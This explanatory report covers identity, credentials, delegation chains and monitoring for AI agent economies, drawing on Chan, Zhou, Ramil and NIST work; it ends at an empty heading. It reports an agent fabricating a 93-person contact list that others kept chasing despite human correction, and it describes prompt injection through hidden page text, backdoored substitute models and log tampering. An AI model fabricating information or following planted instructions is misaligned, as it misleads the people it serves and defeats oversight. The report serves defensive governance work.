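# Verifiable Identity and Traffic Monitoring as Tools for Governing Economies of AI Agents

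## What it means to identify and monitor an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling tools or spending money, towards a goal with little human input. A chatbot that buys a plane ticket is an agent, but one that only recommends a flight is not. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent economy is a market in which agents buy, sell, negotiate or hire each other. Researchers and companies have proposed two tools for keeping such a market accountable. Verifiable identity gives an agent credentials that strangers can check cryptographically and trace to a responsible party. Traffic monitoring means observing what agents send each other, and the results, to catch fraud, collusion or malfunction.

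*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes agents as working in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. The model does the planning, and ordinary software around it turns its output into actions. One design can run as many copies at once, each with its own instructions and memory, and the framework counts every running copy as a separate agent. An agent ID, as used here, therefore belongs to one running agent rather than to the underlying model or product, so two copies of the same product, one buying timber and the other selling it, need separate IDs.

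Agents can also start or hire other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a job. Sub-agents are easy to lose track of. Chan, Ezell and colleagues noted in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created one.

### How much agents buy today

Consumers' agents buy very little so far. Uber's finance chief told analysts on 4 November 2026 that outside AI agents had booked four rides and 500 food deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million trips and deliveries (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). That is about one order in 635,000. DoorDash's chief executive said his company had received "maybe several hundred orders in total". Two of the best-known consumer agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, had launched only in September, and some large companies turn agents away, including United,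 JPMorgan Chase and Amazon, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Uber can also count only the agents it recognises, and an agent working through a customer's own logged-in browser may look like the customer. But the undercount would have to be enormous for agents to account for a substantial share of orders.

Businesses have gone somewhat further. Reid and colleagues describe agents from a company named Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. They conclude from conversations with industry in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose. The main exception is coding tools that split a task among agents. Much of the writing on agent economies is therefore about a market that its authors expect to develop, and there is little evidence from live trade.

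### A purchasing agent and its keys

Suppose a joinery firm gives an AI purchasing agent a budget of 10,000 dollars and tells it to buy oak for the next quarter. The agent writes to forty timber merchants and negotiates with the cheapest ten. It also hires another company's agent as a sub-agent to arrange freight for at most 1,500 dollars. This might take 300 messages over a few minutes. If the office manager spent thirty seconds approving each one, she would need two and a half hours, and some of the offers would have lapsed.

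She would also stop paying attention. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face a stream of requests come to over-trust the machine, tire, and approve by reflex, and how they may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. This can happen unnoticed, long before anything breaks. With small errands, there is also little effort to save. Uber's chief executive said that the median customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride, so an agent that paused for approval of the price and the pick-up point would save nobody any effort.

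Reid and colleagues suggest leaving irreversible, novel or high-impact actions to people and the rest to automated rules. Some steps may stay with people regardless. United, for example, says that only a human can declare at check-in that a bag contains no explosives. Automated rules need something to check, which cryptography can provide.

The basic device is a key pair, two related numbers of which the owner publishes one and keeps the other secret. A digital signature is a code made with the private key that anyone holding the public key can check. The older of the common schemes, RSA, works even with toy numbers:

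1. The joinery's software picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. It then picks 3 as the public exponent and computes 7 as the private one. (The two fit together because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 2 × 10, the two primes each less one.) It publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 secret.
2. The agent wants to sign an order for twelve boards. A hash function, which reduces any text to a short number, turns the order into, say, 4. The software computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. That remainder is the signature, and it travels with the order.
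3. The merchant's software computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4. It hashes the order it received, also gets 4, and accepts.

If someone had changed twelve boards to 120 on the way, the hash would be a different number, say 9, and the check would fail. A forger would need the private exponent, and to compute it he would have to split 33 into 3 and 11. That is easy with 33, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on today's computers with the numbers of 600 digits or more that real RSA keys use. Many newer systems use different mathematics, but the private key still signs and the public key still checks the signature.

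So far the merchant knows only that whoever holds a certain private key signed this order. A credential connects the key to somebody through a statement signed by an issuer, perhaps a bank or a business registry, that the matching public key belongs until 31 December to purchasing agent 07, which acts for the joinery. The merchant checks the issuer's signature the same way it checked the one on the order, and must already have some reason to trust the issuer. Since anyone can copy a credential, the merchant also asks the agent to sign a fresh random number, which only the holder of the private key can do.

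The joinery then adds a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do. This one lets the agent spend up to 10,000 dollars on timber until the end of March. The purchasing agent signs a narrower mandate for its freight sub-agent. A haulier who receives a booking can trace the signatures back from the sub-agent to the purchasing agent to the joinery. Engineers call these linked signatures a delegation chain.

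To avoid repeating all these checks for every message, the merchant's server runs them once and issues a token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to its later requests. Similarly, a hotel checks a guest's passport once and then hands over a key card. Anyone who holds the most common kind of token can use it, including a thief, so servers usually make tokens expire after minutes or hours.

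An expiry date ends credentials that everyone has forgotten about. Revocation, which means cancelling a credential or mandate before it expires, is for emergencies. If the joinery learns that someone has stolen the agent's key, it asks the issuer to revoke the credential, and the issuer adds it to a list of cancelled ones. This protects only merchants who check the list. A merchant who checked at nine o'clock and issued a token valid for an hour may honour it until ten, even if the issuer revoked the credential at five past nine. Reid and colleagues conclude that in long chains of agents, a revocation has to interrupt work already under way, because a check at the start of the task will miss a later revocation. They also warn of sub-agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them, and propose shutdown signals that pass down the chain, with time limits as a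 backstop.

### Four questions that people run together

Discussions of agent identity often treat four questions as one. Authentication establishes who is acting, using the signature and the credential. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, as set out in the mandate. Attribution establishes which agent and which principal performed an action, and therefore who answers for it. Only monitoring can reveal what the agent is actually doing, which may differ from what it is permitted to do. The payments industry's Know Your Agent checks address several of these questions at once.

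An order can be authentic even though nobody authorised it. For example, the freight sub-agent has no right to buy timber, but it can ask the purchasing agent to add twenty boards of walnut to the order. If the purchasing agent complies, the merchant receives a request with a valid signature, within the budget, for wood the joinery never wanted. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider agents built on language models especially prone to it, because developers generally don't train the models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. They recommend checking the authority behind a request again at every sensitive action, and never treating another agent's message as proof of permission.

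Authentication also cannot stop a Sybil attack, in which one party obtains many valid IDs and poses as a crowd, because each ID will pass.

Attribution can fail even when authentication works. If five employees run agents through one shared account, the records will show which account was used but not whose agent acted. Reid and colleagues think organisations can close this gap with existing technology, by giving each agent its own ID and a named owner. They are less hopeful about establishing which agent caused a harm. The record may be incomplete, which better logging can fix, or the decisive step may be hard to find even in a complete record. Sometimes there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better IDs do not help in that case, because no single agent is to blame.

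Monitoring an AI agent does not require keeping records. Chan and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring, which flags or blocks an action as it happens, from activity logs, which someone reviews afterwards. They compare real-time monitoring to a messaging service that deletes abusive messages without storing anyone's chats. Some cloud companies already sell businesses real-time monitoring of language models without storage. Such filters suit clear rules such as spending caps or forbidden tools, but harm that builds up slowly requires logs, which Chan and colleagues note may have to be kept long after the agent has stopped running.

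### Who can see the traffic

Depending on its position, an observer may see the content of messages, only metadata (who contacted whom, when, and how much they sent), or only outcomes such as prices and completed sales.

| Observer | Content | Metadata | Outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, when it also runs the model | Everything that goes into and out of the model | Its own agents' contacts | Only those that appear in the agent's inputs and outputs |
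| Hosting platform, such as a marketplace | Messages sent through the platform, unless the agents encrypt them | Which accounts met, and when | Deals closed on the platform |
| Network operator | Normally none, because of encryption | Network addresses, times, volumes | None directly |
| Counterparty | Its own conversation | Its own contacts | Its own deals, and public prices |

The top row needs qualifying, because Chan and colleagues separate the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who operates it and serves it to users. The deployer can see all the inputs and outputs if it chooses to collect them. One company often does both jobs, but when the joinery downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, the developer sees nothing. Chan and colleagues then look to the companies that rent out computing power, which can at least notice a very large deployment by how much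 it uses.

In the timber example, no one can see all the interactions. The company serving the purchasing agent can read its messages to and from the freight sub-agent, but cannot see how the sub-agent dealt with hauliers. The hauliers see only their own bookings. Reid and colleagues observe that each organisation's logs, IDs and monitoring stay within that organisation unless someone builds a way to connect them with those of others.

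This matters most for collusion, where agents coordinate for a shared gain against the interests of those they serve or trade with. If three timber merchants' agents raise the price of oak together, each quote looks ordinary to the customer who receives it. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for prices that move together and using agent IDs to work out which agents have been in contact. Correlated prices alone are weak evidence, since a poor oak harvest would also produce them. Metadata could strengthen the case without anyone reading the messages, for example by showing a burst of messages between the three agents before every price rise. Metadata would not help detect tacit collusion, in which the agents exchange no messages.

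When agents run people's errands, records about the agents are nearly records about the people, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse these records. They add that agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of the activity passes through a few deployers. They argue that anyone who consults the records should get only as much detail as a legitimate purpose requires. Aggregate statistics may be enough for some purposes, while someone investigating a particular user could obtain identifiable records by showing a compelling need, getting a third party's approval, or both.

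### Two limits

Verifying an agent's identity reveals nothing about its intent or its principal's. A merchant could hide text in a product page that steers the joinery's agent towards overpriced boards. When the agent places the order, every check passes because the signature is valid, the credential is current and the sum is under 10,000 dollars. A swindler with a registered company can also get a genuine credential. Identity does give the victim somebody to pursue afterwards. It also lets the victim refuse to deal with that party again, provided new identities are not too easy to obtain.

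A log helps only if someone can read it in time to act. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event there when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days. The agents' identities were never in doubt, and people who read the chat repeatedly told them that there was no list. Each agent still lost more than eight hours before a person stepped in and ended the search.

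That mistake only wasted time, but the joinery's agent commits money to other companies in deals the joinery cannot undo alone. Reid and colleagues note that a firm in this position depends on the other side's cooperation, its contract or the courts, all of which work at human speed. If the office manager doesn't open the log until Friday, the merchant may already have cut and shipped the boards on Wednesday.

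## IDs for individual AI agents: the research proposals

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, developed the idea of agent IDs in three co-written papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, January 2024) left open whether an identifier should point to a particular agent or only show that some agent was involved. A few months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) chose to identify the particular agent and worked out what its ID might look like. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) then placed IDs among other shared systems that agents may need, such as ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

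### Why the ID belongs to a running agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, an ID refers to an instance, which Chan and colleagues define as a user together with one history of interaction. For a chatbot, that is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions, one has malfunctioned, or an attacker has hijacked one. If somebody hijacked the joinery's purchasing agent an hour ago, a timber merchant learns little from the product's general record. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one particular Boeing 747 but can lead to records about the whole type.

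Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can split in two. If a user regenerates a chatbot's answer and then continues from both versions, the two conversations no longer affect each other. Chan and colleagues would give each conversation its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor. They would let a reloaded session keep its old ID, because earlier incidents may still help explain how the agent behaves. Fine-tuning the model would change the part of the ID that names the system.

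Without rules like these, a user could clear a troublesome agent's record by restarting it. Users can still easily evade the rules by pasting the old conversation into a new session. A deployer could look for this by comparing inputs across a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive check may be appropriate only in high-stakes domains.

### What the ID contains and who can read it

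For a first version of an ID, Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers include or link to a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or were created by it. An ID could also carry the longer list that *Visibility into AI Agents* calls an agent card: the agent's goals and permissions, the tools it can use, and the people and companies behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds certificates from auditors or others, for example about how much autonomy the user has granted or whether the agent deletes sensitive information after use.

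Whether the ID should reveal the user is a separate choice. Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for linking an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, and they stress that this doesn't require publishing the name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it in a legal dispute, much as internet providers share customer details with criminal investigators. A merchant might then see only that the agent is linked to a real person. However, it is hard to stop anyone who learns the name from passing it on.

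The services, users and other agents that deal with an instance would receive its ID directly, as text sent with each request. Auditors and regulators would get it from records. Some recipients would also have to pass it on. For example, a bank that carries out a payment for an agent should show the agent's ID to the other party.

Deployers are the natural issuers of IDs in this scheme because they run the agents and can usually tell when a new session starts. But they would miss some agents. For example, if a user writes a program that combines the answers of two hosted agents, neither agent's deployer will notice that a third agent now exists.

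A merchant who receives an ID also needs to know that it is genuine. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. Ordinary web encryption prevents the first, altering the ID in transit, and a digital signature prevents the second, inventing an ID and attributing it to a reputable deployer. The third is copying a genuine ID and attaching it to a different agent. To counter this, Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding the ID to each of the agent's outputs, and point to C2PA, an existing standard that binds statements of origin to images and other content.

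None of these measures ensures that an ID's contents are true. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have passed every check and still misinformed its reader. Certifiers can also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence from Edelman that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

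### From a scam call to the person behind it

The clearest case for linking IDs in *IDs for AI Systems* is a telephone scam. The incident is hypothetical, and the numbers below are only for illustration:

1. A user starts an agent and tells it to run phone scams. Its deployer gives the agent the ID A-100 and keeps a private record of which account started it.
2. A-100 creates sub-agents, some of them with other deployers. One of them gets the ID B-7, which names B-7's deployer and links back to A-100.
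3. B-7 asks a telephone company to place calls. The company takes the ID and stores it in its record of each call.
4. Victims complain to the telephone company, which looks up the calls and notifies the police.
5. The police go to B-7's deployer, with a warrant if they want to see its logs. The link leads them to A-100, then to A-100's deployer, and finally to the user.

Suppose the telephone company had instead relied on OAuth, the most common login token system, in which a service issues a token that lets a piece of software act for one of its users. The company could cancel B-7's token and stop the calls. But if B-7 was also sending text messages through another company, it would have a different token there, and the two companies would have no common identifier to show that they were dealing with the same agent. Neither token would refer to A-100, which may never have logged in to either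 service and could create B-8 a minute later. Chan and colleagues add that OAuth tokens don't cover dealings between agents. Different services can see the same IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but IP addresses can change and several people may share one.

Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs might save the police time here, since the police could already ask internet providers to trace the IP addresses. The benefit seems larger in another of their examples, where an agent malfunctions and floods several websites with junk. Each site can block the agent, but only a shared ID lets the deployer see that all the complaints are about one agent and shut it down.

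The scam investigation also depends heavily on step 2. B-7's deployer has to learn somehow that A-100, rather than a person, opened the new session. A scammer would prefer a deployer that doesn't ask, or would run the sub-agents on his own machines. Chan and colleagues answer that the telephone company could refuse to connect any agent without an ID. This would push scammers towards deployers that issue IDs, but it would do little about an agent that passes as a human customer.

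### Why deployers would adopt IDs

Deployers need incentives to issue IDs, because doing so takes work and exposes their agents to complaints. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an agent makes a large transaction. Services could set lower limits on how fast agents without IDs may send requests, and large companies could avoid dealing with such agents. Chan and colleagues see a precedent in HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which became normal without a central enforcer because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it and certificates became easy to get.

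They recommend only limited experiments, in settings where agents move significant sums or contact people, and would still admit agents without IDs. They have reason to be cautious, because if important services accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to put up with whatever those deployers did with their data, as Chan and colleagues warned in *Visibility into AI Agents*. As a gentler alternative, that paper suggests that the law could treat users who run their own agents more leniently if they voluntarily adopt identifiers.

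HTTPS is an imperfect comparison, because a browser can always tell whether a site has a certificate, while a service often can't tell whether its visitor is an agent. A service that also deals with ordinary software can't demand IDs from every nonhuman visitor, since ordinary programs have none. Chan and colleagues therefore propose agent channels, separate entrances that would offer agents simpler pages and higher limits in return for an ID. In January 2025, they thought this might be urgent, because agents still struggled with websites made for people and would have less reason to use a separate entrance once they improved.

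IDs are also hard to introduce because an ID is useless until other parties recognise it. A tool for undoing an agent's mistakes, by contrast, helps the first company that installs it. Chan and colleagues note that organisations with few resources may prefer to work on such tools.

### Stolen IDs, targeted agents and agents without a host

A thief who can use somebody else's ID can send spam or break into computers in that person's name. The more investigators trust IDs, the worse this is for the innocent owner, who may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues conclude that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Owners may also lend their IDs, or use a good ID to buy something for someone who couldn't, as some adults buy alcohol for minors.

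IDs also help attackers choose their victims. If a log leaks, it may show which agents handle large sums and which websites they visit regularly. An attacker could then plant instructions on one of those websites and wait for a particular agent to read them and transfer the money. Chan and colleagues raise this as a risk of their own proposal. An anonymous agent is harder to single out. The same records can expose the user's habits, which harms the user's privacy even if nobody attacks the agent.

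Many agents will have no deployer to issue an ID, because anyone can download an open model and run it. Chan and his co-authors suggest an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the non-profit organisation that issues free certificates to websites automatically. This would keep services from locking out people who run their own agents, but services would probably learn less from these IDs than from ones issued by deployers. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address. An automatic issuer of agent IDs could similarly check that an applicant controls a key, but it couldn't determine which model the applicant runs, what the agent has done in the past, or whether the agent has created others.

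### Binding the ID to the model and tools

Even an accurate ID can go out of date. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists when to revoke a certificate as an open question, since an agent may change as it runs. Suppose an auditor certifies the joinery's purchasing agent with two tools, one for email and one for placing orders, and the next week the agent adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its key is the same and its credential is still valid, so nobody it deals with will notice the change.

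Zhou (2026), of the company Genupixel Technology, uses the term "silent capability escalation" for an agent gaining tools after it has been certified. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes a certificate that stops working when this happens. The certificate contains the agent's model and a hash of its tools. To make the hash, software lists each tool's name, version, code and permissions in a standard order and converts the list into one number. When the agent later requests access to something, the verifier's software recomputes the number from the current tools. If a browser has been added, for example, the numbers differ, and the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation approves the new list. The hash excludes conversations and memories, so the agent doesn't need a new certificate whenever those change.

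This seems a clear improvement on a certificate whose list of tools is never rechecked, but it has gaps. For tools whose code is secret, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier can change what the tool does without changing the hash. If an approved tool lets the agent write and run programs, the certificate will record that ability but not what the programs do. The list must also come from a trustworthy source. In one version of the scheme the agent recomputes the hash itself, and a compromised agent could presumably keep submitting the old list. A separate program between the agent and its tools, as in one of Zhou's demonstrations, avoids this problem for every tool call that passes through it.

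Zhou calls this first requirement capability integrity (G1) and adds two others. Behavioural verifiability (G2) means that someone else can check whether the agent ran the model named in its certificate. Interaction auditability (G3) requires tamper-evident records. Both parties to an exchange sign a record that contains hashes of the messages, and each record includes a hash of the one before it, so a later change to any record breaks the chain. Others still have to trust the company that keeps the records not to leave any out.

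Zhou argues that an agent economy needs all three, and tests this with twelve attacks:

| Attack | Requirement | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a tool after certification | G1 | Blocked |
| Replacing a tool's code under the same name | G1 | Blocked |
| Giving a sub-agent a higher rank than one's own | G1 | Blocked |
| Forging a chain of certificates | G1 | Blocked |
| Delegating further down than the limit allows | G1 | Blocked |
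| Pooling the credentials of several low-ranking agents | G1 | Blocked |
| Swapping the model | G2 | Detected |
| Slipping a phishing link into the output | G2 | Detected |
| Shifting the blame in a dispute | G2 and G3 | Resolved |
| Altering the log after an incident | G3 | Detected |
| Feeding the agent poisoned search results | G3 | Traced afterwards |
| Planting instructions that spread to later agents | G3 | Traced afterwards |

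Zhou tested nine of the attacks with short automated programs, each checking whether the software rejects one prepared example. These tests show that the code works as designed, but they show little about whether it would stop a determined attacker. The framework doesn't stop the last two attacks in the table, but it leaves a record that an investigator can use to find where the poisoned text came in.

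A more realistic trial used a chain of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude models. The system caught all seven of Zhou's attacks, while OAuth and a standard logging system caught none. The comparison is a little unfair, since OAuth's login tokens were not designed to detect a new tool. The system raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, so Zhou estimates that the true false-alarm rate is below 3.3 per cent per run.

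Routine checks take little time. Verifying a certificate takes about 0.1 milliseconds and writing a record about half a millisecond, and all the checks together added 10 milliseconds to a one-minute run of the five agents. A version that lets an agent prove it has an approved set of tools without revealing which ones takes about 14 milliseconds per verification. That is a small delay for a company that doesn't want competitors to know its tools.

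### Can anyone verify which model ran?

G2 is the most ambitious part of the framework. A signature shows that the agent sent a message, but not which model produced it. Secure hardware can attest to what ran, but most companies that offer models over the internet don't provide it. Another research system, BAID, produces a mathematical proof of the model's whole computation, which takes about two minutes per interaction. Zhou's main alternative is replay, in which a verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the two answers.

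This requires models to give nearly the same answer twice. Zhou sent each prompt ten times to nine models from seven companies, with deliberate randomness switched off. (The paper reports 5,400 requests, although nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000.) The main measure of similarity is the share of positions at which both texts have the same character, which is harsh because one extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it. The average similarity was 0.54 for answers from the same model and 0.11 for answers from different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched itself at 0.99, but Kimi K2.5 did so at only 0.17, so two of Kimi's answers to the same question were hardly more alike than answers from different models.

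The verifier then has to choose a threshold below which an answer counts as suspicious. Zhou sets it at 0.10 for prose. The average match between different companies' models is 0.114, which is above the threshold, although Zhou states that it is well below. On the published numbers, a typical answer from the wrong model would therefore pass, but the average covers all kinds of task and may be lower for prose alone.

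A single threshold for all tasks doesn't solve the problem. At the best threshold Zhou found, 0.146, the pass rate for honest answers is 57 percentage points higher than for substituted answers. Zhou assumes elsewhere that only about 2 per cent of substituted answers pass. If that holds here, only 59 per cent of honest answers pass, and the verifier wrongly flags about four in ten. Zhou also proposes using four measures of similarity and flagging an answer that fails any of them, which should catch more substitutes but can only add to the false alarms.

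Zhou's mathematical guarantee runs into the same difficulty. If a substituted model gives a noticeably different answer on a fraction *p* of prompts, its chance of passing *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.5 per cent and 100 checks, this is 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. A model that passes all 100 checks therefore differs from the declared one on at most 4.5 per cent of prompts, with 99 per cent confidence. The calculation is correct, but an honest agent must also pass every check. If it has a 99 per cent chance of passing each one, it will pass all 100 only 37 per cent of the time. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the checks, so it offers little protection against an attacker who trains a model to misbehave when it reads one rare phrase.

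Zhou did test models with hidden triggers of this kind, made by modifying three small open models, and replay caught about 99 per cent of them. But these models look easy to detect, because they matched their originals at only 0.057, about half the average match between models from different companies. Zhou acknowledges that a more careful attacker might produce a substitute that is harder to detect.

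In the trial with five agents, only one of the seven attacks needed replay. In that attack, an agent returned text written by the attacker, which matched the declared model's answer at 0.00, below the threshold of 0.85. The agent's certificate named Claude Sonnet 4, whose answers matched each other at 0.82 on average in Zhou's measurements, so some honest answers would also have failed. The 10 milliseconds of overhead can't include replay, because running a model again takes about as long as running it the first time. Zhou makes the same point elsewhere in the paper, where full checking uses at least half of the computing budget.

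A faster cryptographic option keeps the texts private, but it proves only that two texts match. It still requires trusting that whoever produced the second text used the declared model.

Replay could work for code and for models as consistent as Haiku 4.5, if the verifier has access to exactly the same version of the model. Zhou's evidence doesn't show that it would work for ordinary prose or for less consistent models. Even a perfect replay would miss some of the attacks that matter most to the joinery. If hidden text on a merchant's page tricks the declared model into placing an order, the model will read the same text during the replay and place the same order again.

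Verification is harder when agents work in a chain. If nobody can replay the freight sub-agent, replaying the purchasing agent shows only that it correctly processed whatever the sub-agent sent. Zhou proves that one agent that can't be replayed breaks verification for every agent after it, and recommends putting the most consistent models in the middle of the chain.

### Behavioural fingerprints and the A2A card

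*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes a different way to detect when an agent's model has been swapped, using a four-layer framework called ABCD. The algorithmic fingerprint (A) is a hash of the model. The behavioural fingerprint (B) is a record of how well the agent performs over time, which should fit the declared model. The cryptographic identity (C) is an identifier that the agent's operator generates from a public key without asking anyone. Delegation (D) ties the agent's actions to a human principal for a limited time.

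Ramil and colleagues disagree with Chan and his co-authors about who should issue IDs. They think that no central registrar can keep up with agents that are copied and deleted at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other. But identifiers that need no issuer are also free for attackers, and Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register as many as they like. Protection against Sybil attacks therefore has to come from the other layers, mainly the requirement that each agent have a human principal.

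The behavioural layer is needed because a hash alone is only a declaration. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier design by Huang and colleagues, in which an outside issuer vouches for the model's hash, because an attacker who takes over the issuer can certify a swapped model. A behavioural check doesn't depend on the issuer. It may also suit prose better than Zhou's replay, because a model can word its answers differently each time and still perform equally well. But because the check measures performance, a substitute that performs normally until it meets a rare trigger would probably pass. Ramil and colleagues leave out secure hardware so that their design works on as many machines as possible, which makes it depend heavily on the behavioural layer.

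Delegated liability goes further than anything in Chan's papers. The principal commits collateral before the agent acts, because in decentralised finance (trading on blockchains without a bank) one malicious action can empty a fund before anyone can dispute it. Chan and colleagues claim only that binding an agent to a person could provide evidence that the agent made a contract on that person's behalf. They add that others, such as a manager who reviewed the agent's work, might share the responsibility. A signature can establish who authorised the agent, but the share each person owes is a legal question.

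The term "agent card" now has a second meaning. In A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol through which agents find and instruct each other, the Agent Card describes an agent to others that might use it. It need not include the history of incidents or the responsible people that Chan and his co-authors wanted on an agent card. Zhou proposes to put the certificate, the chain of certificates above it and the hash of the tools into a field of the A2A card reserved for optional extensions, so that existing agents could continue to work unchanged. An agent whose operator leaves the field empty would still have a valid card, so each merchant would have to decide whether to turn it away.

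## NIST's design for delegated authority in agent identity systems

A merchant can require proof of an agent's authority only if the buyer's software provides it in a form the merchant's software can read. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, began working on this problem in February 2026. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstrations from commercial products and publishes instructions for reproducing them, is handling the work.

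### From a list of questions to ten tenets

NIST began by asking for advice in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last longer than one task, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. It also asked how to apply least privilege, the rule that nobody gets more access than the job requires, to an agent whose actions are hard to predict.

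The proposed project would cover only agents that a company runs on its own systems for office work, security or software development, leaving agents from untrusted outsiders for a possible later stage. The joinery could have used the resulting advice to control its purchasing agent, but the advice would not have helped a timber merchant decide whether to deal with that agent.

NIST received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, which reports a conference talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper. More respondents wanted to extend the existing identity standards than to replace them. NIST decided early on to look at agents that serve consumers.

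NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* drew on these responses to describe five bad habits. People share their passwords with agents, give them credentials that stay valid for months, grant them far more access than they need, run them under an employee's own account, and rely too much on human approval. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, gives ten principles for avoiding such problems.

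By then NIST had started using "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* attributes the change to a September 2026 executive order that prescribes the term for federal agencies. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI agents" for the same agents that the February paper called AI agents, so the new term implies nothing about what they can do.

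### What the tenets are meant to prevent

The left-hand column below lists the protections the tenets call for, according to Biometric Update's summary, next to the failure each one guards against.

| Protection | Failure |
| --- | --- |
| An identity of the agent's own | An agent impersonates the person whose login it uses |
| A link to whoever launched the agent | Nobody answers for what the agent did |
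| Minimal access | The agent accumulates permissions from finished tasks |
| Temporary access | A stolen credential works for months |
| Revocable access | The agent carries on after its owner has noticed a fault |
| Human involvement when the stakes rise | The agent does something irreversible that no person considered |
| Permissions kept apart from the agent's own decisions | Text that the agent reads tricks it into widening its access |
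| Deterministic access decisions | An attacker talks the guard round |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | A hijacked agent removes the traces |

The rows on permissions and deterministic decisions address prompt injection, in which attackers plant text that a language model will treat as an instruction. Developers train models to resist it, but a model that resists most attempts may still follow a cleverly worded one. The tenets therefore have a separate program decide on access. If the model tries to spend 2,500 dollars, the program compares that with a limit of 2,000 and refuses, however the request is worded.

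NIST had heard this argument in another consultation, on agent security in general. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others asked for at least one such layer outside the model, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The filings also cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90 per cent of the time. These figures are a better reason to want an outside layer than the companies' agreement, because some of the companies sell related products. Okta, for example, sells identity management and asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities".

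NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans demonstrations in company and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with worked examples.

### Borrowed logins

Suppose the joinery's office manager lets the purchasing agent use her login to the accounting system. The log records that she changed a supplier's bank details on Tuesday at 14:02, but the change could also have come from the agent or from a thief who found her password in the agent's configuration file. Although the log is complete and unaltered, it doesn't show which of them acted. It lacks non-repudiation, the engineering term for ensuring that whoever performed an action can't credibly deny it later. The manager could deny a change she made, and she would also struggle to clear herself if the agent or a thief made it.

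A shared login also makes the agent hard to stop, because the joinery would have to change the manager's password, and every other program that uses it would stop working. NIST reports that people and companies commonly share logins because it is the quickest way to get an agent working. A fixed key issued to the agent for one service is only slightly better, since anyone who copies the key can use it. One existing remedy, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

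In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent that does a job for the business should run under its own identity alone. An agent that sorts support tickets, for example, needs to read the queue and change labels, and belongs to no particular employee. When an agent does a task for one person, he says, each request should carry both the agent's identity and that person's. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do, and the log shows both names.

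The rule is harder to apply to consumers. A shop has no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared her password, the shop may not notice that it is dealing with an agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to issue agents with credentials bound to their users, but in August NIST described this work as in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easy to use.

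### Three tokens

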